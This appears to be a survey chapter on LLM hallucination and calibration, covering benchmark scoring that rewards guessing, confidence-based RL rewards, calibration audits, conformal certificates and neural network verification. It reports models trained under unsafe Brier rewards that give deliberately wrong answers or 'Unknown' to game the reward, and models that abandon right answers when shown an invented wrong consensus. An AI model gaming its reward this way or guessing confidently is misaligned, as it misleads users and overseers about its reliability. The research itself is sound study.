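Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right therefore scores p points on average if it answers and zero if it abstains. Guessing gives a higher average score even when p is 1%, so a developer who selects models by benchmark score will tend to select those that guess.

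*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the work by Kalai and colleagues, examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's scoring guide, "I don't know" could get fewer points than an answer with factual errors. The paper also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

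The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose we want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t. Let a correct answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t). Answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, misprints the middle value as 2.)

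Exams for people have long used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, because the right amount of caution depends on it and differs between a pub quiz and a drug dose. When the prompt told the two OpenAI models to guess because only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini reached 21.8% accuracy and o4-mini 20.2%, which suggests that GPT-5-mini had looked less accurate before only because it declined to answer more often.

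### The SimpleQA experiment

The same paper tests whether stated penalties would change which techniques look worthwhile. In February 2026 the researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all of SimpleQA, with and without a check against false answers. In the check, the model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

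The prompt contained only the question in one condition and also stated the scoring rule in the other, for penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The prompts expressed the rule as partial credit for abstaining (such as 75% credit instead of a penalty of 3), which leads to the same decisions. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | No rule stated, no penalty | No rule stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
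|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is the share correct minus the share wrong, so the error rates can be calculated from the first two columns. Without the check, GPT-5 got 49% right and scored 0.05, so it got about 44% wrong. With the check, it got 42% right and 14% wrong. The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it.

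When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Abstaining is pointless when there is no penalty, so for that case the researchers replaced the check with one that picks the better of two answers. The no-penalty result needs some care, because picking the better answer could raise accuracy under any grading rule.

The models adjusted to the stated rule, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored higher at a penalty of 1 when the prompt mentioned the penalty than when it did not, but all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to answer nothing. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although the instructions told it to answer only when its chance of being right was above 75%.

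The experiment shows that whether a safeguard looks like an improvement can depend on the grading rule. It doesn't test whether developers would train models differently if leaderboard rules changed. Users also seldom tell a model what confidence they require.

### Training models to state honest confidence

Developers can also put confidence into the training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For questions with checkable answers the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as the benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

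reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% costs 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% costs only 0.01.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so many questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. They tested the trained model on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

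| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward almost eliminated calibration error on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one point. With the ordinary reward, the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.50, so stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying wrong answers. The combined reward raised the AUROC to 0.69. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced calibration error only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

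Calibration was much weaker outside the training task. An error of 0.21 means confidence and accuracy differ by 21 percentage points on average. When asked the same unfamiliar question several times, the model sometimes gave incompatible answers whose confidences added up to more than 100%.

A follow-up from October 2026, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), found a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Lee and Lee trained it on mathematics and tested it on other subjects, where its calibration error was 0.34 before training, 0.48 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.22 with the combined reward. Their own variant reduced the error to 0.17. It asks the model to state a second confidence in its reasoning, and adds a penalty if the two confidences differ when the answer is correct, or if the second is high when the answer is wrong.

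With these extra penalties, the model no longer maximises its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. If both penalties have a weight of 1, for example, a model with an 80% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by saying about 69%. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so part of the variant's advantage may come simply from stating lower confidence.

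### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Training on the Brier penalty alone can favour wrong answers when the model chooses what to answer, even though the penalty is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model's best answer to a hard question has a 40% chance of being right. If it gives that answer with 40% confidence, the expected Brier penalty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence, the penalty is 0.

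| Reward | Best answer, stated at 40% | Deliberately wrong answer, stated at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08 | 0 |

With the combined reward, an answer that has probability p of being correct, and is given with stated confidence p, scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This is never negative and rises with p, so the model always does best by giving its most likely answer. Doubling the penalty p(1 − p) changes the average to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between zero and one half.

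In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards are safe in general. If a reward encourages honest confidence and gives a right answer at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero, the model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose. The combined reward just passes this test, because both answers get 0. With a doubled penalty it fails, because a right answer at 0% confidence gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0.

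Their analysis also connects these rewards to the exam penalties. An examiner could draw the threshold t at random, with low values more likely than high ones (a density of 2(1 − t)), and count an answer only if the stated confidence q is above t. A right answer would then earn 2q − q² on average and a wrong one would lose q², which is exactly the combined reward of Damani and colleagues. Tan and colleagues prove that no such average over thresholds gives a model an incentive to answer wrongly.

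They then trained small models with safe and unsafe rewards. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B after training on two sets of mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, with and without missing sources.

| Questions | Correctness only | Combined reward | Doubled Brier penalty | Brier penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
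| HotpotQA, sources missing, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA, sources missing, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA, complete | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 0.0% |

With the Brier penalty alone, the model stopped giving right answers altogether. The effect of the doubled penalty varied widely by dataset. On HotpotQA with missing sources, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones, which is consistent with giving up mainly where it was unlikely to be right. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath it gave up on everything, including easy problems it could otherwise get right about half the time. On BigMath it hardly changed, even on hard problems where giving up would have raised its expected reward. The calculation shows which rewards create an incentive to give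 up, but not whether a particular training run will lead the model to do so, and Tan and colleagues leave that question open.

A low calibration error after such training could therefore mean that the model has learned to fail predictably, so it has to be reported alongside accuracy. A safe reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. Tan and colleagues tested one that leans towards underconfidence, and the model trained with it had 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems.

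### How many labels an audit needs

Calibration becomes harder to check as models improve, because most of the evidence comes from their mistakes, which become rarer. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 99% for every answer, but only 98% of its answers are right. In 100 checked answers, it would make two mistakes on average, while a calibrated model with the same stated confidence would make one. Random variation can easily obscure that difference. In 1,000 answers, the averages are 20 and 10, which is usually enough to tell the two models apart.

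*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) generalises this into limits on how many labelled answers an auditor needs. Detecting a miscalibration as large as the error rate ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels. Measuring the calibration error to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels when the gap between confidence and accuracy can vary from one confidence level to another. If a model's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the first requirement grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold. The paper sometimes conflates the two requirements, although detecting miscalibration is a different task from measuring it. An auditor who can choose which answers to label, based on the model's stated confidence, can reduce the number of labels needed for measurement to the order of 1/ε.

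For m labelled answers chosen at random, the smallest calibration error that an audit can reliably resolve is roughly

(Lε/m)^(1/3),

where L limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions, Wang puts this floor at about 0.025. Differences in accuracy are visible down to about 0.006.

The same formula is a useful check on ConfidenceBench. With 200 questions, an error rate of 24% and L = 1, the floor is about 0.11. This is a rough worst-case figure, but it exceeds the leading models' calibration errors, which range from 0.067 to 0.086, so their order on that measure means little. Asking the same questions three times doesn't help much, because it adds no new questions. Flash-Lite's calibration error of 0.344 is well above the floor.

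### Auditing without labels

Wang argues that no method can guarantee a correct estimate of calibration without labels, which are expensive to collect. This includes asking a model to assess itself and checking whether its answers agree. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer, and an auditor has 10,000 of its answers but no answer key. The calibration error is 0 if 90% of the answers are correct and 0.9 if all of them are wrong. The auditor cannot tell these cases apart, because the questions, answers, stated confidences, and the model's reasoning and internal numbers are identical in both.

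Any method that uses only this material must therefore give the same estimate in both worlds. An estimate of 0.45 is off by 0.45 in each, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. More answers or more computing power would not help. A second model that grades the answers without a key faces the same limit. (Wang states the bound as one half, but the printed proof adds a gap of 1 to the model's confidence, which would put its accuracy above 100%. The example here avoids this.)

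This is a worst case because it allows any relation between a model's outputs and the truth, including a model that sounds sensible and is always wrong. Real models are usually more regular. In Wang's tests on MMLU, answers with higher confidence were more often right for all three models. An auditor who is willing to assume something about how outputs relate to the truth can learn from unlabelled data. For instance, the check in the SimpleQA experiment assumes that two separate attempts are more likely to agree on a right answer than on the same wrong one. The check worked well for three of the models and less well for Claude Opus 4.5, but finding this out required SimpleQA's answer key.

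A different approach assumes that a model's internal activity differs between right and wrong answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to predict whether its forecasts of real events would prove correct. They used 11,835 forecasts with known outcomes from two models in the GLM family. On questions held out of training, the probes were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. A trained probe can rate new answers without labels if the link it learned between internal activity and truth still holds for them.

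## Statistical certificates and where they stop holding

A confidence score can rank answers usefully even when its percentages are wrong. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, turns such a ranking into a certificate. It returns a set of possible answers with a *coverage guarantee*, which means that the set contains the right answer at a stated average rate, such as 90%. The method works with any model and any score, but it needs labelled cases that were not used to train the model.

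### Setting the threshold

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain a simple version called *split conformal prediction*. Let α be the share of misses the user will accept.

1. Set aside n labelled cases before training.
2. Give each case a score that is higher the worse the model's output fits the recorded answer. For a multiple-choice question, this can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
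3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, return every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If this score is 0.7, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 35%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two.

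This works because the new question's score for its right option can be ranked with the 99 earlier scores. If the new question is the same kind of case as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places (leaving ties aside). The set contains the right option exactly when that score is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90/100.

For other values of n and α, the same argument gives

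coverage = (rank of the threshold)/(n + 1),

which is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With only eight labelled cases and α = 0.1, the rank would be 9, which is one more than the number of scores, so the method has to return every option. A 90% guarantee therefore takes at least nine labelled cases, and a 99% guarantee takes at least 99.

The argument holds however good or bad the model is. A poor model gets high scores on the labelled cases, which raise the threshold and make the sets larger. A set of all four options always contains the correct answer but is useless, so a coverage figure means little without the average set size.

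### Why the promise concerns an average

The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the labelled cases and the new one are equally likely to have appeared in any order. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. A threshold set on last year's users may fail on this year's, and a threshold set on ordinary questions may fail on questions later selected for being hard.

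The 90% is also an average over possible batches of labelled cases. A developer normally collects one batch and keeps the resulting threshold, so its long-run coverage may be a little above or below 90%. With 99 labelled cases, the standard deviation of that coverage is about three percentage points.

More importantly, the 90% is an average over the people who use the system. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure, using ranges with 95% coverage. If 5% of the patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and the 95% guarantee would still hold.

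A patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can provide this without further assumptions. When the inputs vary continuously, no earlier patient matches the new one exactly, and the data can't rule out that people with exactly these features respond quite differently. A method that guarantees coverage for every input, whatever the population, must therefore give ranges of infinite average length at almost all such inputs. If similar patients have similar outcomes, coverage for individual inputs is possible, but only in the limit as the number of labelled cases grows.

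Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of patients. Aiming for 99.5% coverage overall meets this requirement, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they make up at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of it. But this makes the ranges much wider, and they proved that no method can do substantially better when the requirement applies to every possible group of that size. Restricting the requirement to a limited family of groups, such as patients similar to a given one, allows narrower ranges. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that some newer methods improve coverage for particular inputs in practice but still target average coverage.

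### Deleting doubtful claims from an answer

A written answer doesn't come from a short list of options. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) address this by making answers less specific. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true for more possible birthplaces than "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm", so the vaguer statement serves as a larger prediction set.

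Their method uses a language model to split an answer into separate claims, gives each claim a confidence score, and deletes the claims whose scores do not exceed a threshold. To set the threshold, people first label every claim in n answers as true or false. Each answer's score is the highest confidence score among its false claims, because a threshold at that level would delete them all. With 99 answers and α = 0.1, the threshold is again the 90th smallest of these answer scores. By the same ranking argument, at least 90% of new answers will contain no false claims after filtering.

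Suppose an answer makes five claims, with confidence scores of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and only the claim scored 3 is false. A threshold of 3 deletes every claim scored 3 or lower, which removes the false claim but also the true claim scored 1. An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so the guarantee can hold even if little or no text remains.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. A claim's confidence score was the number of times it reappeared in five more GPT-4 answers to the same prompt. For short biographies, deleting roughly half the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, deleting a tenth had the same effect.

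They also split each dataset at random 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. Average coverage was close to the target, but the standard deviation across splits was about nine percentage points. A developer who labels only 25 answers could therefore get a threshold whose coverage is well off the target.

### Thresholds that vary by group

A single threshold for all answers can produce very uneven coverage. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, using answers about eight topics and a coverage target of 80%. For Gemma-3 12B, a small open model, coverage ranged from 65% on artworks to 88% on films.

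They then trained a small network to predict from the prompt how strict the threshold should be. This brought coverage to between 78% and 81% on every topic. The 80% average is still guaranteed, because the final threshold comes from a separate batch of labelled answers, but the coverage on individual topics was only measured, not guaranteed.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for each group, such as each type of medical question, by setting a separate threshold for it. The groups must be chosen in advance, and a group with few labelled answers gets a stricter threshold.

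Their method also scores claims jointly. It combines three language models' estimates of the probability that each claim is true, sorts the claims from most to least probable, and multiplies the probabilities together as it goes down the list. Each running product roughly estimates the chance that all the claims so far are true. For claims at 99%, 98%, 95% and 70%, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.9 would keep the first three. The coverage guarantee holds even if these estimates are inaccurate, because the threshold comes from labelled answers.

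The table shows the share of claims that each of three methods kept. The middle method, by Cherian and colleagues (2024), adjusts the threshold based on features of the prompt and answer.

| Answers | Target coverage | Single threshold | Cherian and colleagues | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical | 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Medical | 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
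| Biographies | 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies | 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Biographies | 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

All three methods came close to the target coverage on average for the medical answers, so coverage alone would not distinguish a filter that keeps half the text from one that keeps 2% of it. Much of the deleted text can be true. In tests by Rubashevskii and colleagues, the adaptive threshold and the single threshold each deleted about 80% of the correct claims, even with a coverage target of only 80%.

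### Filtering chains of reasoning

Deleting one step of a proof can leave later steps without support. In the usual proof that √2 is irrational, "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²", so an answer that keeps only the later statement has a gap. Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by recording which steps depend on which, and keeping a step only if they also kept every step it relies on.

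Their confidence scores were based on how often a step reappeared in repeated answers. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, instead trained a scorer on 30 features of each step, including its position and its links to other steps. They trained it to keep as many true steps as possible after filtering.

They tested both approaches on 202 competition mathematics problems, with solutions averaging 7.3 steps. At a 97% coverage target, the trained scorer kept 1.76 steps per problem on average, compared with 0.73 for the older scorer, although its coverage was up to half a percentage point from the target. At 98% and 99%, the trained scorer deleted every step, even though 81% of the solutions contained no mistakes. With so few labelled problems, the estimate of a very strict threshold is unstable.

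One of their examples shows how a score based on repetition can mislead. A correct 12-step solution used Vieta's formulas, which the model rarely chose when it solved the problem again. With a target of 94%, the older scorer deleted all 12 steps, while the trained scorer kept nine.

### Who decides that a claim is true

Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in labels that crowd workers had made for earlier studies, so they labelled the claims themselves, using Google to check facts. They counted subjective claims as correct. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o as the labeller and compared its verdicts with human judgments on 40 claims. The two agreed well (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), and in most disagreements GPT-4o had rejected a correct claim. Forty claims are too few to rule out a systematic mistake on one of the eight topics.

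The certificate guarantees only that at least 80% of filtered answers contain no claim that GPT-4o would reject. If GPT-4o accepts a popular myth as true, the filter may keep it, and a test that uses GPT-4o's labels would not detect the error.

The label can also stand for something other than truth. In *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the ranking argument to guarantee that a summary keeps at least a chosen share of a document's important sentences. They set each threshold with 100 labelled documents. They note that a doctor and an administrator may mark different sentences of a hospital record as important, and each would then get their own threshold. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the sentences in the record are true.

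### Certifying a rule for accepting answers

For tasks with a single final answer, a system can either accept the answer or set it aside for a person to check, and the user needs to know how often accepted answers are wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use the ranking argument to guarantee that a model will answer at least a chosen share of questions and decline the rest. Their bound on the accuracy of those answers is less reliable, because they treat accuracy on the labelled cases as the true accuracy. With 100 labelled cases, the measured accuracy could easily be off by five percentage points.

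*Certified by Abstention*, by Balaji (2026), examines certificates that do allow for sampling error. They apply to reasoning traces, each made up of a model's written working and its final answer. A *verifier* scores each trace, and the system accepts those above a threshold. Under the certificate, at most a share α of accepted traces are wrong. This guarantee may fail with probability at most δ over the choice of labelled problems.

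The standard procedure tries up to 20 thresholds and divides δ among them, because each one is another chance of a lucky result. It then applies an exact version of the calculation for a clean test pass. If m accepted traces contain no errors, they support an error rate below α only when

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ/20.

For α = δ = 0.1, this requires m to be at least ln(200)/−ln(0.9) = 50.3, so the smallest accepted set the procedure can certify has 51 traces, all correct. Balaji calls this number the *certification floor*. If 5% of the accepted traces are wrong, which is half the permitted rate, the procedure needs about 195 accepted traces.

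Only accepted traces count towards the minimum, so the number of labelled problems usually has to be much larger than that minimum. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the study, had an error rate of about 9%, and there were 74 labelled problems for setting its threshold. Certifying a 9% error rate takes at least 58 correct traces, so the verifier would have to rank all of the roughly seven wrong traces below the top 58.

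### Certificates that are valid but usually wrong when issued

When no threshold passes, the procedure issues no certificate and accepts nothing. This satisfies the guarantee, since a system that accepts nothing makes no errors. Suppose we repeat the procedure 1,000 times with fresh labelled problems and δ = 0.1. The guarantee allows up to 100 failures, so if the procedure issues only 50 certificates, all 50 could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

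More generally, if the procedure issues a certificate with probability P, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ/P, or 100% if P is below δ. Balaji calls this *validity by abstention*. Real test sets are too small to show whether a particular certificate is wrong, so Balaji simulated verifiers with known error rates, drawing 20,000 batches of labelled problems for each setting. The AUROC column shows how well the verifier separated right traces from wrong ones.

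| Error rate before filtering | AUROC | Labelled problems | Target error rate | Certificates issued | Issued certificates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% of draws | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% of draws | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% of draws | 69% |

In every setting, the procedure issued a wrong certificate in at most 0.3% of all draws, far below the permitted 10%. However, a certificate issued in the last setting is still likely to be wrong. Most of the failures were small, with a median true error rate 4% to 12% above the target, or about 10.4% to 11.2% for a target of 10%. In one further setting, the procedure issued only two certificates in 20,000 draws, and both were wrong, with error rates more than 50% above the target.

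The main experiment used seven open models with up to eight billion parameters, five kinds of verifier and about 37,000 graded traces. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions whose answers are easy to grade automatically. Balaji nonetheless limited each model to between 67 and 158 labelled problems for setting thresholds, to imitate tasks in which an expert has to grade every answer by hand.

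Balaji reports the main results for three of the verifiers, giving 21 combinations of model and verifier. When the target error rate was three quarters of the model's own, 15 of these combinations produced a certificate in at most 10% of draws. On average, the system accepted only 5% of traces. With the best verifier, a probe of the model's internal numbers, it accepted several times as many traces as with verifiers built from features that people can inspect.

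Balaji also proposes a procedure that issues certificates more often. It fixes the list of thresholds before anyone labels the problems, starts with a set large enough to be above the floor, and moves to larger sets until one fails the test. The procedure doesn't have to divide δ by 20. It can issue a wrong certificate only if the first threshold in the sequence whose true error rate is too high passes the test, and the probability of that is at most δ. The average share of accepted traces rose from 5% to 16%, and the share of draws with a certificate rose from 10% to 28%.

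More labels also help, but how much depends on the verifier. In simulations with an error rate of 16%, a target of 12% and an AUROC of 0.76, the new procedure issued a certificate in most draws once it had about 200 labelled problems, and with about 500 it accepted half of all traces. With an AUROC of 0.66, it accepted fewer than half even with 3,000 problems.

### A change of task

Balaji then applied the verifiers and thresholds from GSM8K to the same models' answers on other benchmarks, covering science, common sense and logic. This breaks exchangeability, so the certificates' guarantees no longer apply.

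In 45 of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and verifier, the model's error rate on the new task was above the certified limit. In 40 of those 45, the error rate among accepted traces was also above the limit. The limit held in all of the other 27, where the new task was easier. At the median, the error rate among accepted traces was 94% of the rate among all traces, so filtering made very little difference, and whether the old limit still held depended almost entirely on how difficult the new task was.

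### Answers selected for a high score

Developers often use a verifier to choose between answers as well as to accept or reject them. The model attempts a problem many times, and the system keeps the attempt the verifier scores highest. This favours correct attempts, but also wrong ones that the verifier overrates.

Balaji tested this with two models and up to 32 attempts per problem, keeping the thresholds that came from unselected traces. The table gives the error rate among accepted traces for the two main verifiers, counting only the draws that produced a certificate. One verifier used the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and the other was the probe.

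| Model and verifier | Target | One attempt | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, word probabilities | 10% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 10% | 8.7% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, word probabilities | 16% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 16% | 11.2% | 11.0% |

Selection pushed the error rate above the target in three of the four cases. The exception was also the only case in which accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts. Across all draws, however, the share with too high an error rate never exceeded 5.6%, because most draws led to no certificate. A developer who monitored only that share would see a figure well below the permitted 10%.

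### A model that sees other models agree on a wrong answer

Coverage can also fall when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They set a threshold for 90% coverage while each model answered alone. They then repeated each question with an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same answer. Each result is an average over 2,000 random splits of the questions, with half used to set the threshold and half for testing.

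When the other models agreed on a wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When they disagreed with each other or agreed on the right answer, coverage was about 94%. In one of the three runs, the wrong consensus removed the right answer from the set in 19.8% of cases and added it in 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points.

The size of the fall is surprising because the threshold was very loose. The models had given the right answer almost no probability on more than a tenth of the questions, so reaching 90% coverage meant including any option with a probability above about 0.04%. After the invented conversation, the right answer fell below even that level in about a quarter of cases.

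The effect varied greatly by model. When each model had its own threshold, coverage under a wrong consensus was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Qwen and Gemma were about equally confident when they answered alone, so that confidence would not have predicted which would keep its coverage. A better predictor was how often a model switched from a right answer to the wrong consensus, which a developer can measure before use. These models are all small, and the percentages may be quite different for current large ones.

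### Repairs and what they need

If the mix of questions changes but the link between a question and its score stays the same, a developer can *reweight* the labelled cases so that kinds of question that are more common in the new setting count for more. This requires a sample of questions from the new setting, but not their answers.

Noh and colleagues tested reweighting on medical questions. They set thresholds on questions that tended to get accurate answers and applied them to questions that tended to get false ones. Without reweighting, coverage in their three risk groups fell to between 82% and 88%, below the 90% target. Reweighting raised it to between 89% and 94%. It also reduced the share of claims kept from 57% to 35% in the low-risk group and from 55% to 27% in the medium-risk group, but hardly changed it in the high-risk group.

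Reweighting changes nothing in Hu and Su's experiment, because the questions are identical in both conditions and so every weight equals one. A developer could treat the conversation as part of the input, but the weights would then depend on how often such conversations occur. Anyone who can write the other models' messages can change that frequency after the developer has set the threshold.

A stricter target helps a little. With a 95% target, coverage was about 86% when the consensus was wrong. The loss of coverage disappeared only with a 99% target, where the sets contained almost every option.

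Setting the threshold again under the new conditions restores exchangeability directly, but it requires labelled cases from those conditions. Hu and Su did this for a system that averages the four models' probabilities, using labelled questions that included the wrong consensus. Coverage returned to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. If the system acted alone only when its set contained a single answer, and otherwise asked a person, it would act alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under the original threshold with no invented conversation.

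The same repair works for answers selected by a verifier, provided the labelled traces went through the same selection. In Balaji's experiment with 32 attempts, the certificates became valid again, but in three of the four main cases the system accepted at most 0.5% of traces. The exception was again the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, where the share of traces accepted rose from 9% to 22% because selection had made the model's answers more accurate.

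For each new task, the developer needs fresh labels from that task, and again needs enough of them to meet the minimum for certification. With a single threshold fixed in advance and no mistakes among the accepted answers, certifying an error rate of at most 10% with δ = 0.1 still requires at least 22 accepted answers.

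## Proofs about trained neural networks

A trained network is a fixed formula built from additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, so researchers can prove that its output satisfies a stated condition for every input in a stated region. Unlike a statistical certificate, such a proof needs no labelled cases.

For an image classifier, the region might be every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness step out of 255 at each point, and the condition might be that all of these images get the same label. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and each can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same. That makes about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, too many to test one by one.

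A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove such a statement or find a *counterexample*, an input in the region that breaks the condition. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a proof of a false statement, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

### A network with two neurons

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider

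y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1,

and suppose the aim is to prove that y is never negative.

*Bound propagation* finds limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5. Their difference is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

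These bounds are correct but too loose to settle the question. They allow the first neuron to be 0 while the second is 0.5, which would require x to be both 0 and 1.

The second neuron switches on at x = 0.5, so a verifier can split the region there and write each neuron as an expression in x. Below 0.5, the second neuron is zero, so y = x, which runs from 0 to 0.5. Above 0.5, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The exact range is 0 to 0.5, which proves that y is never negative. (Intervals alone would give 0 to 1 after the split, which is enough for this proof but leaves the upper limit too high.)

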